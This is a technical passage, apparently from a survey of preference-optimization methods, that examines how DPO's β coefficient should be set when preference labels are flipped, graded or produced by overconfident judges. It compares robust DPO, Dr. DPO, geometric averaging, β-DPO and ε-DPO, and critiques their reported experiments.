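This loss has its minimum in the right place, although they reject it because its average differs from the DPO loss on the original labels. In the example, it is lowest when the expression in brackets equals 74%, which happens when σ(βh) is 90%. It also gives much less weight than DPO to labels that the policy strongly contradicts. If the policy gives the recorded winner only a 1% chance of being preferred, the gradient weight is 0.03β, compared with 0.99β under DPO. Training should therefore be slower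 to memorize flipped labels, but also slower to correct a policy that was confidently wrong.

It's easy to apply the wrong correction by accident. Mintlify's *DPO Trainer*, a copy of the documentation for the TRL training library, shows that the robust loss takes its flip rate from a setting called `label_smoothing`, a name that usually refers to the conservative correction. PyTorch's *DPOLoss* documents a setting with the same name in the torchtune library, where it defaults to zero.

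### Tests of the two corrections

Chowdhury and colleagues tested both corrections on IMDb film reviews. A fine-tuned GPT-2-large continued the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was high for positive reviews. They trained on about 10,000 pairs, all with a clear difference in reward, and flipped 40% of the labels.

After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on the original labels. Trained on the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The conditions suited robust DPO. It was given the exact flip rate, and the run went through the data only about 1.6 times, which left little opportunity to memorize flipped labels. The comparison also measured only reward, so it did not penalize a policy for moving further towards positive reviews.

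Smoothing did better in ordinary RLHF, where it applies to the reward model. The average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.87 with the conservative loss and to 0.94 with the robust one. Smoothing may do better there because RLHF sets the KL penalty in a separate stage, so smoothing the reward model's labels doesn't cap the policy directly.

On HH-RLHF, where nobody knows the true flip rate, the differences were smaller. Chowdhury and colleagues set q to 10% and measured the improvement in win rate over the starting model. For Llama-2-7B, the improvement was 51% with robust DPO, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with conservative DPO. The order was the same for GPT-2-large, at 24%, 22% and 18%.

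Wu and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF for one epoch at β = 0.1, with up to 40% of the labels flipped. The table gives the share of held-out pairs each model ranked correctly, and includes their own method, Dr. DPO.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
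| 20% | 61.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 55.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Conservative DPO hardly changed the accuracy. That isn't surprising, because smoothing changes how wide the gap should be but not which response should win.

The win rates are harder to interpret. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred DPO's answers to those in the dataset 49% of the time, down from 54% without flips. But Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 57% to 62%, and robust DPO's rose from 52% to 54%. Wrong labels are unlikely to improve a model's answers, so the win rates are probably noisy, or GPT-4 favors something the labels don't measure. All these runs used the same β, so they can't show whether DPO would have matched the other methods at a different β.

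### How Dr. DPO discounts doubtful pairs

Dr. DPO doesn't need an estimate of the flip rate. It gives each pair a weight proportional to

σ(βh)^(1/β′)

where σ(βh) is the policy's implied probability that the recorded label is right, and β′ is a new coefficient, separate from β. Labels that the policy finds implausible therefore count for less. A very large β′ makes all the weights equal, which gives ordinary DPO.

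At the default of β′ = 1, Dr. DPO's reweighting cancels the extra influence that flipped pairs have under DPO. When the policy implies a 90% preference for the right answer, a flipped pair has nine times the gradient weight of a correct one under DPO, but Dr. DPO multiplies it by a factor one ninth as large as a correct pair's. The formula uses the reweighting that makes the labels look most plausible, which is closer to a best case than to the worst case Wu and colleagues say they optimize for.

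Dr. DPO also changes how far the policy moves. When β′ is above 1, minimizing its loss over many labels on a pair multiplies the log-odds of the preference by β′/(β′−1). With β′ = 2, this doubles the log-odds, just as halving β would. If flipping 20% of the labels had reduced a 90% preference to 74%, the doubling would bring it back to 89%. At β′ = 1 or below, the optimal log-odds are infinite for any majority, so even a 51% preference would eventually become absolute. This did not happen in the trained models. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO ended 7.96 nats from the reference policy and DPO ended 8.32 nats from it.

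Dr. DPO's weights depend on the policy being trained, so if the policy strongly favors a wrong answer, Dr. DPO will discount the labels that could correct it. At the start of training, h is zero and every pair has the same weight, so this problem should appear only if the policy learns to favor wrong answers early on.

### Why poor responses can call for a smaller β

Wu and colleagues give a formula in which the best β falls as noise rises:

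β = √(V/(2η))

V is the variance of the rewards across the reference policy's responses, and η is the limit, in nats, on the policy's KL divergence from the reference. The formula comes from setting η equal to the optimal policy's KL divergence, which is approximately V/(2β²) for small moves. If V is 1, a limit of 0.5 nats gives β = 1, and a limit of 2 nats gives β = 0.5.

The formula has no term for noise. Noise is linked to η only by the argument that an unreliable reference policy requires a wider search for a better one, and so a larger η. This is reasonable if the reference policy is the problem. Suppose the reward gap between a good and a bad answer is 2.2. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the good one 90% of the time. If the reference policy gives the good answer only 10% of the time, β must be 0.5 to reach the same 90%.

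The experiments support this version of the claim. On the film-review task, Wu and colleagues damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on text from an untuned GPT-2-large. When all the fine-tuning text came from that model, DPO did better at β = 0.01 than at β = 0.1. On HH-RLHF, the best β fell as they fine-tuned the reference policy on a larger share of rejected responses.

Since only the reference policy was damaged, these results show that good labels can justify moving further from a bad starting point. They don't show that unreliable labels need a smaller β. ZeroEntropy's advice is compatible with this because it applies to the opposite case, a sound starting model with doubtful labels. Both cases are called "noise", so a developer who reads only the conclusion of either source could easily change β in the wrong direction.

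### Experiments that vary the flip rate and β together

When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the film-review labels instead of damaging the reference policy, DPO stayed well below its performance on the original labels, even at a lower β. A smaller β can restore the size of the optimal move, but not the information that the flips removed. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that when a fraction q of the labels is flipped, robust DPO needs about 1/(1−2q)² times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many for q = 10%, 2.8 times for 20% and 25 times for 40%.

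The film-review runs also fit the calculation that flipped labels reduce how far training moves the policy from the reference model. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, the KL divergence grew more slowly over one epoch. Flipping a fraction q of the labels should reduce the average gradient at the start of training to 1−2q of its original size, which is 80% with 10% flipped and 40% with 30% flipped.

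Wu and colleagues also varied β and the flip rate together on both datasets. They used the results to show that Dr. DPO improves on DPO whatever the β and is less sensitive to the choice of β. They don't discuss whether the best β for ordinary DPO rises or falls with the flip rate.

The available theory gives no clear reason to link β to the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error for a simplified model whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters. The flip rate and β appear in separate factors of that bound, so the same β minimizes it at every flip rate. Im and Li prove a guarantee for short training runs, in which β affects only the number of steps covered. That number is proportional to 1/β², so halving β quadruples it. In the one-pair equation, the implicit reward margin early in training depends on β² times the number of steps, so the guarantee roughly applies only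 while margins are still small. The flip rate that the model can tolerate depends instead on the number of pairs and on how distinct the two classes of example are.

Im and Li tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with statements that a model with a certain trait would or wouldn't endorse. The statements about one trait, a desire to remove safety precautions, were close together in the model's internal representation, with a separation of 5.1. The statements about another, a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents who can't communicate), had a separation of 18.3. Im and Li flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels and trained for two epochs. Accuracy declined almost linearly for the first trait, and began to decline at a lower flip rate than for the second. The model only had to classify each statement, which is much easier than writing an answer, but the results suggest that the same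 flip rate can be harmless in one dataset and serious in another, so a rule that sets β from the flip rate alone is unlikely to work well.

More recent methods mostly handle flipped labels pair by pair and leave the overall β unchanged. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or should be a tie, and adjusts training accordingly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it outperformed the competing methods at flip rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, using the same settings each time.

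*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) applied the method from *β-DPO*, which adjusts β during training and filters out unusual pairs, to SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 1.8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.2 points higher on Arena-Hard when trained with the adaptive version than with plain SimPO. The gain could come from the filtering, the changes in β, or both. Without a reference policy, β only sets the scale of the margin, so the result is weak evidence about how strong the KL penalty should be when labels are noisy.

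## Can graded labels set the size of the move instead of β?

Graded labels can make a policy move further on strong preferences than on weak ones, but β still sets the overall scale. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that using one β for every example assumes all annotations are equally decisive. One response is to give each pair its own β, but the methods in this section keep a single β and encode preference strength in the label or the loss.

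Some of these losses give each pair a finite target for the log-ratio gap h, while others only change how hard a pair pushes on the policy. The table compares them at β = 0.1 for a pair where 60% of raters prefer response A and a pair where 90% do. The push is the gradient weight at h = 0, and the offset and reward gap both equal the log-odds of the preference.

| Loss | Target h, 60% pair (nats) | Target h, 90% pair (nats) | First push, 60% pair | First push, 90% pair |
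|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels (DPO) | infinite | infinite | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Soft labels | 4 | 22 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Reward-model distillation | 4 | 22 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| DPO with an offset | infinite | infinite | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Geometric averaging | infinite | infinite | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The pushes are best compared within a row, because a change of learning rate can rescale a whole row.

### Soft labels and reward targets

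The most direct method is cross-entropy on soft labels, the averaged loss from earlier sections with a separate p for each pair:

loss = −p · log σ(βh) − (1−p) · log σ(−βh)

Label smoothing uses the same formula with one fixed rate. The gradient weight is β(p − σ(βh)), which reaches zero at h = log-odds(p)/β and then changes sign, so the loss lowers h if h exceeds this value.

If the data contain scores instead of probabilities, someone has to choose how to convert them. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the Bradley-Terry formula and shows how the result varies with a scale factor γ, which is the same as the sharpness k. Suppose a judge gives two answers 8 and 6 points. With γ = 0.5, the difference becomes a 73% preference and a target of 10 nats at β = 0.1. With γ = 2, it becomes a 98% preference and a target of 40 nats.

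Verdicts such as "slightly better" and "much better" can be used without numerical scores. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models ordered verdicts with ordinal regression and notes that the approach extends to DPO if the implicit reward replaces the reward model's score. A standard ordinal regression divides the margin scale into intervals, one for each verdict. If "slightly better" covers margins from 0 to 2 and "much better" covers everything above 2, "slightly better" is most probable at a margin of 1, or h = 10 at β = 0.1. The probability of "much better" keeps rising as the margin grows, so the top grade behaves like a hard label.

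Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, skip the conversion to probabilities. They train a reward model on the preference data, then fit the implicit reward margin to the difference between its scores:

loss = (r_A − r_B − βh)²

The target is h = (r_A − r_B)/β, which is finite for any finite scores. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimizes this loss also maximizes the original reward objective, for any positive β. So β again sets the strength of the KL penalty, as it does in that objective. IPO is the special case in which every pair has the same reward gap.

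Under distillation, the push is 2β(r_A − r_B − βh), so it grows linearly with the reward gap. With soft labels, the first push can't exceed β/2. A reward model that greatly overrates a few responses could therefore do more damage under distillation than with soft labels.

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on Reddit summaries, using preference data with a deliberate length bias. An "oracle" reward model relabelled the data and later scored the results. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. On these sets they trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, for 10,000 steps. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, distillation did significantly better than DPO and IPO, and a version of distillation with five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, usually did best. When longer summaries won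 more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

The single reward model learned from the same biased labels as DPO, so it had no extra information about how strong each preference was. Its advantage probably came from pooling evidence across pairs and from giving finite targets. The run covered the data about five times, which gave hard-label DPO many chances to memorize votes, although a validation set guided the choice of checkpoint. Adding a KL term to DPO without distillation didn't give the same benefit.

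On Anthropic's helpfulness data, without an artificial bias, distillation from one reward model tied with DPO, with each winning 48.2% of their direct comparisons. The five-model version won 49.7% and lost 46.9%. Reward targets didn't remove the need to tune β. The search covered seven values from 0.01 to 100, and the best value for the DPO-based methods tended to fall as the length bias rose.

### Demanding a larger margin from stronger pairs

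Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the hard label but subtract an offset Δ that grows with the difference in quality:

loss = −log σ(βh − Δ)

The offset shifts DPO's loss curve by Δ/β nats. If Δ equals the log-odds, the shift is 4 nats for the 60% pair and 22 for the 90% pair. The loss keeps falling beyond these values, so they aren't targets. A soft label would stop the 90% pair at h = 22, but with the offset the push there is still 0.05, as strong as DPO's push at the start of training.

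In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set Δ to the logarithm of the score difference d. The loss then simplifies to

loss = log(1 + d · e^(−βh))

and the first push is β · d/(1+d). When d is below 1, Δ is negative and the pair pushes less than it would under DPO. For the film-review task, the scores run from 0 to 2, and two positive reviews can differ by at most 0.5. At β = 0.1, a pair that differs by 0.01 has a first push of 0.001, and a pair with the maximum difference of 2 has 0.067. So this version mostly reduces the influence of near-ties and demands only a little more from strong pairs.

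The toxicity experiment shows the same thing more clearly. GPT-Neo-2.7B wrote two continuations of each prompt, and a toxicity classifier scored them. Classifier probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the logarithm of their difference is never positive and no pair pushes the model harder than under DPO. Yet with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset version cut toxicity almost in half, while DPO barely reduced it. The change in the pairs' relative influence can explain this result, but a larger required margin can't.

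On the film reviews, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2-Large at 14 values of β and sampled from each model twice. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, all the results that no other result beat on both reward and KL divergence came from the offset method. With 7,500 pairs, two thirds did. In a comparison of scaling functions, the logarithm reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL of 0.4 nats. The raw score difference, which requires a larger margin from every pair, took about 1 nat to reach the same reward.

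The offset didn't prevent large moves, since the KL divergence was roughly ten times as large with 10,000 pairs as with 7,500. On a summarization task with human scores from 1 to 7, the offset method won 48% to 62% of direct comparisons with DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about five percentage points, so most of these results are compatible with no difference between the methods. When the human scores in a pair differ by one point, the offset is zero and the loss for that pair is the ordinary DPO loss.

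An even simpler method is to multiply the loss by a weight. *GFRIEND* (2025) uses log(1 + exp(α·g)), where g is the difference in preference level between the two responses and α is a setting. With α = 1, a difference of 3 gives a weight of 3.05, and a difference of zero still gives 0.69. The weight doesn't change where a pair's loss is lowest, so the target for every hard-labelled pair is still infinite.

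### What geometric averaging does

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* blends the two responses before comparing them. In the DPO loss, it replaces the probability of the preferred response A with π(A)^p · π(B)^(1−p), and that of the rejected response B with π(A)^(1−p) · π(B)^p. It does the same for the reference policy. Taking logarithms and subtracting leaves A with a coefficient of p − (1−p), or 2p−1, and B with the negative of that. The loss becomes

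loss = −log σ(β(2p−1)h)

Geometric averaging is ordinary DPO with an effective β of β(2p−1). At β = 0.1, that is 0.02 for the 60% pair, 0.08 for the 90% pair, and 0 for a 50% pair, which therefore has no effect. The first push is β(2p−1)/2, the same as with soft labels, so a stronger pair has more influence at the start. Unlike with soft labels, though, there is no target at which the push stops for any p above 50%.

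The one-pair equation from the section on overfitting shows what happens next. The table gives h in nats at β = 0.1, and ct again measures the amount of training.

| Loss and pair | ct = 100 | ct = 1,000 | ct = 10,000 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label, 60% | 0.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Soft label, 90% | 3.5 | 16 | 22 | 22 |
| Geometric averaging, 60% | 1.0 | 9.5 | 65 | infinite |
| Geometric averaging, 90% | 3.7 | 22 | 51 | infinite |

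By ct = 10,000, geometric averaging has moved the policy further on the weak pair than on the strong one. Ordinary DPO shows the same reversal between small and large values of β. So the stronger preference produces the larger move only if training stops early enough. In a real dataset, other pairs would also affect both gaps.

### How well did geometric averaging work?

The main experiments trained PaLM 2-XS on labels from PaLM 2-L, a larger model in the same family. For each pair of responses, PaLM 2-L gave log-probabilities for answering "(1)" or "(2)". These were converted to a preference probability and averaged over both orders of presentation to produce the label. In the standard datasets, most labels were either between 50% and 55% or above 95%. To get more moderate labels, the experiments paired preferred responses with new ones from PaLM 2-L. The experiments also used a dataset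 of everyday plans, such as the steps for seeing a film, and two variants with fewer confident labels.

The table shows how often each trained model beat PaLM 2-L's own response, with PaLM 2-L as the judge. Hard labels record whichever response had the higher preference probability.

| Dataset | Hard labels | Soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
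| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, no labels of 80% or above | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans, mostly low-confidence labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Geometric averaging scored highest on every dataset, about two to three points above hard labels. The order was the same for Gemma-7B on the plans, with 82.6% for geometric averaging, 79.6% for hard labels and 74.3% for soft labels. The differences were statistically significant across test prompts, but each setting had only one training run, so the test doesn't cover variation between runs. A single model supplied the labels, helped choose the checkpoints and judged the results. In a separate check, its judgements matched human judgements on 81.3% of plan comparisons.

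Geometric averaging didn't make training more robust to flipped labels. On the plans, its win rate fell by 4.4 points when 30% of the labels were flipped, compared with 3.6 points for hard labels, though it was still higher.

### Why did plain soft labels do worse?

Soft labels did worst where most labels were only modestly confident. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing text. The soft-label model wrote worse plans even though, on average, it was the best at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. The test pairs included plans written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on which the hard-label model's accuracy fell to 62% and 66%, from 94% on familiar kinds of pairs.

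A toy problem illustrates the proposed mechanism. The policy chose among 100 actions whose rewards rose linearly, and the training data clustered around actions 20 and 70. With soft labels, the most probable action stayed in a low-reward region, while hard labels and geometric averaging moved probability to high-reward actions. The experiments generated text by always taking the most probable next token, so a policy whose most probable output is poor will write poor text even if it models preferences accurately.

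The choice of β is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. The toy problem computes the policy at β = 1, where accurate rewards still leave a lot of weight on the reference distribution. A smaller β would move the most probable action towards higher rewards without changing the labels. For the plans, soft labels used β = 0.1, which limits the target to 13.9 nats when every label is below 80%, while hard labels have no limit. Geometric averaging used β = 0.3, so its first push was three times as large as that of soft labels. The reported search for the best β on the plans found 0.1 for hard labels and 0.3 for geometric averaging, but did not cover soft labels.

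On the Reddit summaries, all three methods used β = 0.5, and soft labels did no worse than hard ones. Another experiment trained one model on both helpful and harmless dialogue, where the preferences often conflict. Soft labels beat hard labels there by 1.2 points on helpfulness and 2.1 on harmlessness. So soft labels aren't always the weakest choice, and a fair comparison on the plans would include them at a β well below 0.1.

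The main measure also favours policies that exaggerate preferences. It counts a win whenever the judge gives the model's response at least a 50% chance of being better, so a 51% preference counts as much as a 99% one. Averaging the judge's probabilities instead gives plan scores of 63.9% for hard labels, 60.3% for soft labels and 64.8% for geometric averaging. This halves the gap by which soft labels trail hard ones.

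### What if the judge is overconfident?

Graded labels are useful only if the judge that assigns them is calibrated, as the loss assumes. A judge is calibrated if, among the pairs to which it gives a 70% preference, the favoured response wins about 70% of the time. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes language-model judges as systematically overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines overconfidence in 14 models, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

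How a developer obtains the probability affects its accuracy. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three ways to get one from a judge: ask it repeatedly and average the verdicts, ask it to state a score, or read the probabilities of the tokens that express its choice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs. Averaged across confidence bands, token probabilities differed from the observed win rates by 27 percentage points and stated probabilities by 12. Most token probabilities were below 20% or above 80%.

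In the lowest band, the judge's token probabilities gave response A an average 3% chance of winning, but A won 31% of the time. The judge therefore overstated a 69% preference for B as 97%. With soft labels at β = 0.1, this error raises the target from 8 nats to 35, which is equivalent to sharpening the labels by a factor of 4.3. Restoring the correct target would require a β of 0.43. Distillation has the same weakness, because multiplying all the reward model's scores by 4.3 multiplies every target by 4.3.

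Geometric averaging is less sensitive to this error. The effective β rises from 0.038 to 0.094, and overconfidence cannot raise it above 0.1, where the method is the same as DPO with hard labels. This may have helped in the PaLM 2 experiments, which took their labels from token probabilities. Averaging over both orders of the responses also moderates the labels. A judge that gives A 98% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second produces a label of 74%. Some of the modest labels may therefore reflect sensitivity to order instead of responses that are close in quality.

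Raising β can't correct all of these errors. When the judge gave A an average probability of 88%, A won 76% of the time, so the judge was overconfident. When it gave 17%, A won 12% of the time, so it was slightly underconfident. In the band around 69%, A won only 46% of the time, even though the label favored it. A developer could instead compare the judge's probabilities with human votes on a sample of pairs and replace each band's probability with the observed win rate. Each band would need enough votes for a reliable estimate.

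A judge's probability also doesn't show whether a 70% label reflects a split in taste or doubt about a fact. If a judge is only 70% sure that scattered light makes the sky blue, a soft label gives the policy the same target as a 70–30 split in taste, even if every informed rater would choose that answer.

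## Should clear-cut pairs get a larger or a smaller β than close calls?

The published methods take opposite approaches. In *β-DPO*, Wu and colleagues raise β when the responses are easy to tell apart, while Lee and colleagues lower it for pairs that the policy already separates well. Both report better results than with a fixed β. The approaches differ partly because the two groups use different measures of how clear-cut a pair is, and partly because a larger β gives a stronger gradient early in training but a smaller gap between the two responses at the end. Their main experiments also probably vary β only slightly from one pair to the next.

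### The low-gap and high-gap experiment

Wu and colleagues compared the original HH-RLHF dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, which they call "low gap", with their "high gap" version, whose rejected responses came from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B. They trained Pythia models of three sizes for one epoch at several values of β and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the dataset's preferred responses.

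On low-gap pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut Pythia-1.4B's win rate from 42% to 33%. On high-gap pairs, a larger β improved the win rate. Wu and colleagues conclude that low-gap pairs are informative enough to justify the large updates a small β allows, while a small β on high-gap pairs leads to overfitting.

But the two versions differ in more than the size of the gap. Human raters compared the responses in the original pairs, while the labels on the high-gap pairs assume, without any comparison, that the original response is better than Pythia's. The rejected responses also came from a model much like the ones in training, which had first been fine-tuned on the preferred responses. DPO on these pairs therefore teaches a model to avoid the kind of text it normally writes, and a small β lets it move far into text that no pair covers.

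The high-gap labels are also unusually consistent. Nearly all of them agree with a rule such as "avoid text that reads like Pythia's", so there are few contradictory labels to keep training from strengthening it. The original labels contain many errors and disagreements, which keep the learned gaps finite. High-gap pairs may therefore need a larger β, even if their responses differ only modestly in value.

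### How β-DPO sets β

The per-pair version of the rule is

β_i = [1 + α(M_i − M₀)] · β₀

Here β₀ is the ordinary coefficient, usually 0.1, and M_i is the pair's implicit reward margin, β₀h. M₀ is a running average of the margins in recent batches, and α sets how strongly β responds. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and M₀ = 2, a pair with a margin of 4 gets a β of 0.2, and a pair with a margin of 1 gets 0.05.

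M measures how well the policy has already fitted a pair, not how clear the preference is. At the start of training, h is zero for every pair, so a near-tie and an obvious correction get the same β. Later, judged by M, a near-tie that the policy has memorized looks more clear-cut than an important correction it hasn't learned.

The next table shows what the rule does to the push on a hard-labelled pair, again with α = 0.5 and M₀ = 2.

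| Margin M | h (nats) | β under the rule | Push under the rule | Push at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −0.05 | −0.019 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.00007 | 0.0018 |

Wu and colleagues want a lower β on close calls to allow larger updates, but lowering β also scales down the gradient. In this example, a pair with a margin of zero contributes no gradient. At a margin of −1, β is negative and training pushes the policy towards the rejected response. That could help if the label is wrong, but it would do harm if the pair is merely difficult. Rho also objects that the rule can produce negative values of β.

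In practice, the per-pair rule did worse than a fixed β. When 10% of the training pairs were high-gap, DPO with a fixed β had a win rate of 50.2%, compared with 49.2% for the per-pair rule. With 40% high-gap pairs, the win rates were 29.2% and 16.8%. Wu and colleagues found that the per-pair rule widened the spread of margins, and they blame outliers for the decline.

A further test applied the rule to SimPO with margins from a separate reward model, ArmoRM, which avoids the problem that M reflects the policy's own progress. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 53.7% with a fixed β to 49.1% with the per-pair rule. With another reward model, PairRM, it fell from 44.7% to 43.8%. The rule therefore did worse than a fixed β even with a better measure of the gap, although SimPO has no reference policy and its β isn't a KL coefficient.

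### Why the batch version says little about individual pairs

Wu and colleagues recommend the version that gives every pair in a batch the same β, based on the batch's average margin. It reached 57.7% when 10% of the pairs were high-gap and 34.9% when 40% were, and it beat the fixed β with both reward models.

Averaging margins over a batch removes most of the variation the method is supposed to use. Suppose margins have a standard deviation of 2 and α = 0.5. A β set for each pair would then typically vary by 100% of its usual value. In a random batch of 64 pairs, the average margin has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so a β set for the whole batch would typically vary by about 12%. Each batch also contains both clear pairs and close calls, which all get the same β. The success of the batch version is therefore weak evidence that clear pairs need a larger β.

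The full method also filters the data. It draws 80% of each batch for training and favours pairs whose margins are near the average. On HH-RLHF, Wu and colleagues tested the two parts separately:

| Method | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| DPO with a changing β | 27.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| Full β-DPO, with filtering | 30.2% | 48.7% | 57.1% |

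The changing β alone added about one point for the two smaller models and nearly four for the largest. Even the larger gain is uncertain, because the largest model's win rate varied between about 53% and 57%, without a clear trend, when Wu and colleagues replaced the running average M₀ with fixed values from 0 to 10.

In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, removing the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients improved performance markedly, which fits poorly with the idea that close pairs are the most informative. They explain that these pairs had the smallest margins and were especially likely to have flipped labels. Their rule for β gives these same pairs the weakest KL penalty.

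The direction of β-DPO has still been influential. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which trains a safety filter for Chinese-language models, includes a per-pair method called MDPO that raises β as the current reward margin grows. Its stated aims are to prevent over-optimisation on pairs the model already handles well and to focus learning on borderline cases. A larger β does reduce the gradient from a pair with a wide margin, so borderline cases contribute a larger share of the total gradient.

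### When clear pairs and close calls get the same target

If a method could measure the true log-odds of each preference and made β proportional to them, every soft-labelled pair would have the same target for h, because that target is the log-odds divided by β. For example, if a 90% preference gets β = 0.1, a 60% preference gets 0.018 and a 99% preference gets 0.21, and the target is 22 nats for all three. IPO also sets a uniform target for hard-labelled pairs, and the objection that such a target ignores preference strength applies to both methods.

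The per-pair rule in β-DPO only partly adjusts β for label strength, because it sets β from the margin the policy has reached instead of from the label. With soft labels, α = 0.5 and M₀ = 2, training balances when the margin M equals the square root of twice the label's log-odds. The table compares the resulting gaps in nats.

| Raters who prefer A | Fixed β = 0.1 | β-DPO, per pair | β proportional to log-odds |
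|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 9 | 22 |
| 90% | 22 | 21 | 22 |
| 99% | 46 | 30 | 22 |

β-DPO thus narrows the difference between weak and strong preferences. With hard labels there is no finite target to equalize, and the rule affects only how fast each gap grows.

### Lowering β on pairs the policy already separates

Lee and colleagues designed ε-DPO to adjust β for each pair without relying on batch averages. At each step, it estimates how the policy would behave if β were slightly smaller, β/(1+ε), or slightly larger, β/(1−ε). It does this by mixing the next-token scores of the current and reference policies, so it needs no extra runs of either model.

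The method then looks at the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one. If this difference would be larger at the smaller β and smaller at the larger β, the pair gets the smaller β. If the order is reversed, the pair gets the larger β. Otherwise, β stays the same. The average β in the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

For a small ε, the test reduces to comparing h with a difference in KL divergence. This difference is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, summed over the tokens of the preferred response, minus the same sum for the rejected response. The method lowers β if h is larger than this difference and raises β if h is smaller. When the two sums are similar, the difference is close to zero and only the sign of h matters, so the method lowers β for pairs that training has already moved in the right direction.

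Lee and colleagues confirmed on HH-RLHF that the pairs given a larger β have smaller average margins, which they describe as the opposite of what β-DPO does. They think confusing pairs need a stronger training signal, which a larger β provides by scaling up the gradient. They suspect that β-DPO failed at the level of individual pairs because it gave confusing pairs too little weight.

The differences between pairs are small at any one step. With ε = 0.01 and a starting β of 0.1, one pair gets 0.099 and another 0.101. The change in the average β can matter much more because it accumulates. If 70% of pairs get the smaller value and 30% the larger one, β falls by about 0.4% per step and reaches a fifth of its original value after 400 steps. This may be why a larger ε made the KL divergence grow faster in the ε-DPO experiments. Much of ε-DPO's success could therefore come from a β that changes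 over the run for all pairs.

Lee and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with ε-DPO had a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of 46.4%, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored 36.7%, compared with 32.6% for DPO. They also compared Gemma 2 2B models trained at four values of β and found that ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's.

Comparisons across papers need some caution because Lee and colleagues took most rival methods' scores from earlier publications. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, they list a DPO score of 26.8%, while Wu and colleagues report 21.0%, although both papers follow the same published setup. The gap of almost six points is about as large as the gain from ε-DPO on Llama.

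### Raising β when the model is uncertain

*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) also gives uncertain examples a larger β. Its method, DualLoop-DPO, combines a fast and a slow adjustment. The fast one multiplies the baseline β by 1 + 4H, where H is the entropy of the batch, a measure of the model's uncertainty. A batch with H = 0.5 therefore gets three times the baseline β. The slow one raises the baseline when a running average of the KL divergence is above a target of 0.04 nats and lowers it when the average is below the target.

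The fast adjustment uses a larger β to make the policy learn more, while the slow one uses it to hold the policy back. A larger β holds the policy back only once margins are fairly wide, at about 2 in the one-pair calculation. With two equally likely responses, a KL divergence of 0.04 nats corresponds to h ≈ 0.6, or a margin of 0.06 at β = 0.1. At such small margins, the slow adjustment could move the policy further from the reference model instead of holding it back.

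Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 pairs for 120 steps, with one random seed. Two language-model judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to DPO with a fixed β in 86% of comparisons. Against β-DPO, DualLoop-DPO's win rate was 91% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge but 64% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The figures against ε-DPO were almost the same.

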